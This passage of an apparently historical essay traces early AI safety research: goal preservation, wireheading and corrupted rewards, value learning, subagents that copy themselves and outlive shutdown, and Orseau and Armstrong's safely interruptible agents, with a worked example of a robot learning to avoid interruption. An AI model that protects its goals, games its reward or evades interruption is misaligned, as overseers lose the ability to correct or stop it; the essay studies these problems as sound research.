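The ANU paper also distinguishes rewriting a goal from falsifying the evidence that it has been met, two failures that Yampolskiy's survey had mixed together. Its theorem covers only the first, and the paper refers readers to Ring and Orseau for the second.

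The result narrows Omohundro's claim considerably. He had expected almost every sufficiently powerful system to protect its goals. The ANU researchers found that an agent does so only if it evaluates the future by its present goals, foresees how its modifications will change its behaviour, and has goals that do not themselves favour a change. Everitt and colleagues later noted that common learning methods fail these conditions. Some do not build a model of the world in which to judge a change, and others, such as Q-learning, assume that they will always act optimally. A hedonistic agent does not regard its way of judging as a defect, so it would have no reason to correct it, even if Omohundro might expect a powerful enough machine to correct such defects.

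### Ideas that others reached separately

Hibbard's article on utility functions had a clear influence on the ANU group, but his prize-winning paper on learning human values did not. Hibbard wrote in 2019 that the paper had its "moment of glory" and "has since been largely forgotten". The ANU review discusses at length how machines might learn human values but never cites the paper.

One of the methods in the review is quite close to Hibbard's. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others had people compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and trained a program to infer a reward function from their choices. Hibbard wanted models of people to explore simulated futures and rate them. Both methods collect judgements of what people see, so that designers do not have to write the goal down. But Hibbard's method needs a model of every human being. Researchers could try the 2017 method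 at once, because it asks real people about things the agent has already done.

Christiano had attended the Singularity Institute's first workshop and Leike had been Hutter's student, so either could have come across Hibbard's paper, but there is no evidence here that they did. The method also clearly descends from inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers had already used to teach a computer to perform helicopter acrobatics. Hibbard did not cite that research, and its readers had no particular reason to find his paper.

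A similar caution applies to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which is partly the core network's own work because Dewey was at FHI. The paper drew on input from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI and became the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed.

One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. Ring and Orseau's robot, which earns its reward by turning in circles, fails in the same way. But the vacuum cleaner example comes from the 2010 edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, and Ring and Orseau published theirs in 2011. Neither example had to come from the other, because anyone who has written reward functions is likely to have met the problem.

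Russell and colleagues also ask how anyone could verify a system that modifies or improves itself many times in succession. This resembles Yampolskiy's grand challenge, but Gordon had worked on verifying self-modifying agents since the 1990s, and MIRI's logicians were studying the problem too. MIRI is the more likely source, because Russell and colleagues describe the difficulty as MIRI did, explaining that by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly establish the accuracy of other systems like itself.

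Yampolskiy had called machine ethics the wrong approach, but "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists it among the subjects that need research. One of its example questions is how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near certainty of expensive damage.

In two papers at AGI-14, Orseau also modelled agents that can copy or teleport themselves, an early idea that found little use. The ANU review cites the papers when discussing the danger that an agent will create subagents, for example by running copies of its code on other machines. The copies might keep running after the original is switched off, and could make more copies. The review lists subagent creation among the problems that had received comparatively little attention.

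### What the outsiders borrowed

The outsiders relied on the core network's work more than the network relied on theirs. Ring, Orseau, Potapov and Rodionov all started from AIXI, and Hibbard describes the agent in his prize paper as similar to Hutter's. The same paper took its psychological evidence from Muehlhauser and Helm of the Singularity Institute. Yampolskiy's work on safe questions built on Bostrom's idea of an oracle, and his wireheading survey drew on proposals by Dewey and Armstrong and on LessWrong posts.

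Omohundro needed the least from the core network. His main tool was the expected utility theorem, which he took from von Neumann and the economists who extended it. He wrote before most of the network's formal papers existed, which may help explain why the network used his argument so widely. By the time Hibbard's and Yampolskiy's papers reached the network, its members already had proposals of their own.

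### The contributors after 2012

Orseau moved furthest into the field's mainstream, first by working with members of the core network and then by joining DeepMind. In 2016 he and Armstrong published "Safely Interruptible Agents", which addresses a practical form of the self-preservation problem: an agent learns that people interrupt certain actions and starts to avoid those actions or the people.

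Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 on a short route and 7 on a long one, but people stop it on half of its short trips, and it earns nothing on those trips. A robot that learns from its average earnings values the short route at 5 and switches to the long one, partly to escape interruption. A robot that values each route by what it would earn if it always took the actions it thought best still values the short route at 10 and keeps taking it. Q-learning works in the second way. The two authors showed how to build variants of popular learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions.

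In 2017 Orseau joined Everitt, Hutter and two others to study agents whose reward signal is corrupt, continuing his work with Ring. They found that the incentive to corrupt the signal falls sharply if the agent can check its rewards against several sources. He also co-authored DeepMind's collection of small test environments for safety problems, including self-modification and reward gaming. By then FHI and a group led by OpenAI were also working on corrupted data or rewards. The problem spread partly because Orseau, who had helped formulate it, went on to work with its new readers, which citation counts would not show.

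Yampolskiy became an organiser as well as a critic. He and Armstrong were among the editors of *The Technological Singularity*, a 2017 book that included MIRI's technical research agenda as a chapter. Yampolskiy's position hardened, and in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argued that nobody has shown that people could control a superintelligence and that those who want to build one should first have to prove that it can be controlled.

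The best formal support for his pessimism is the theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. But engineers need a proof only for the program they intend to run, and they can refuse to run any they can't prove safe. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers have checked mathematically against a formal specification.

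They also give reasons to doubt that this success will carry over to AI. A robot's designers know only part of the environment it will work in, and a program that learns is harder to verify than one that does not. The available guarantees for learning programs mostly cover unrealistically simple cases, and even those need impractically large amounts of data. Yampolskiy's practical doubts are therefore stronger than the claim that control is impossible.

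Omohundro took the opposite view. In 2023 he and Tegmark proposed that powerful AI systems should search for programs together with proofs that the programs are safe, and that simple, trusted software should check the proofs. Yampolskiy had demanded nearly the same thing in 2011. The proposal was a change for Omohundro, who had told his AGI-08 audience that trying to stop machines from improving themselves was hopeless and had recommended designing them with human values.

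The plan has a limit that Russell and colleagues had already stated. A proof of safety shows that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements. It gives no protection if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. For example, a checker could confirm that the vacuum cleaner will always collect as much dirt as possible, but the floor could still be dirty.

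Hibbard's interest shifted from the design of agents to the law. In his 2019 essay, he cited Russell's count of about 300 efforts to write ethical principles for AI, and said he believed one aim of these efforts was to substitute voluntary standards for mandatory ones. He wanted mandatory standards and, above all, openness from developers about how their systems work and what people use them for.
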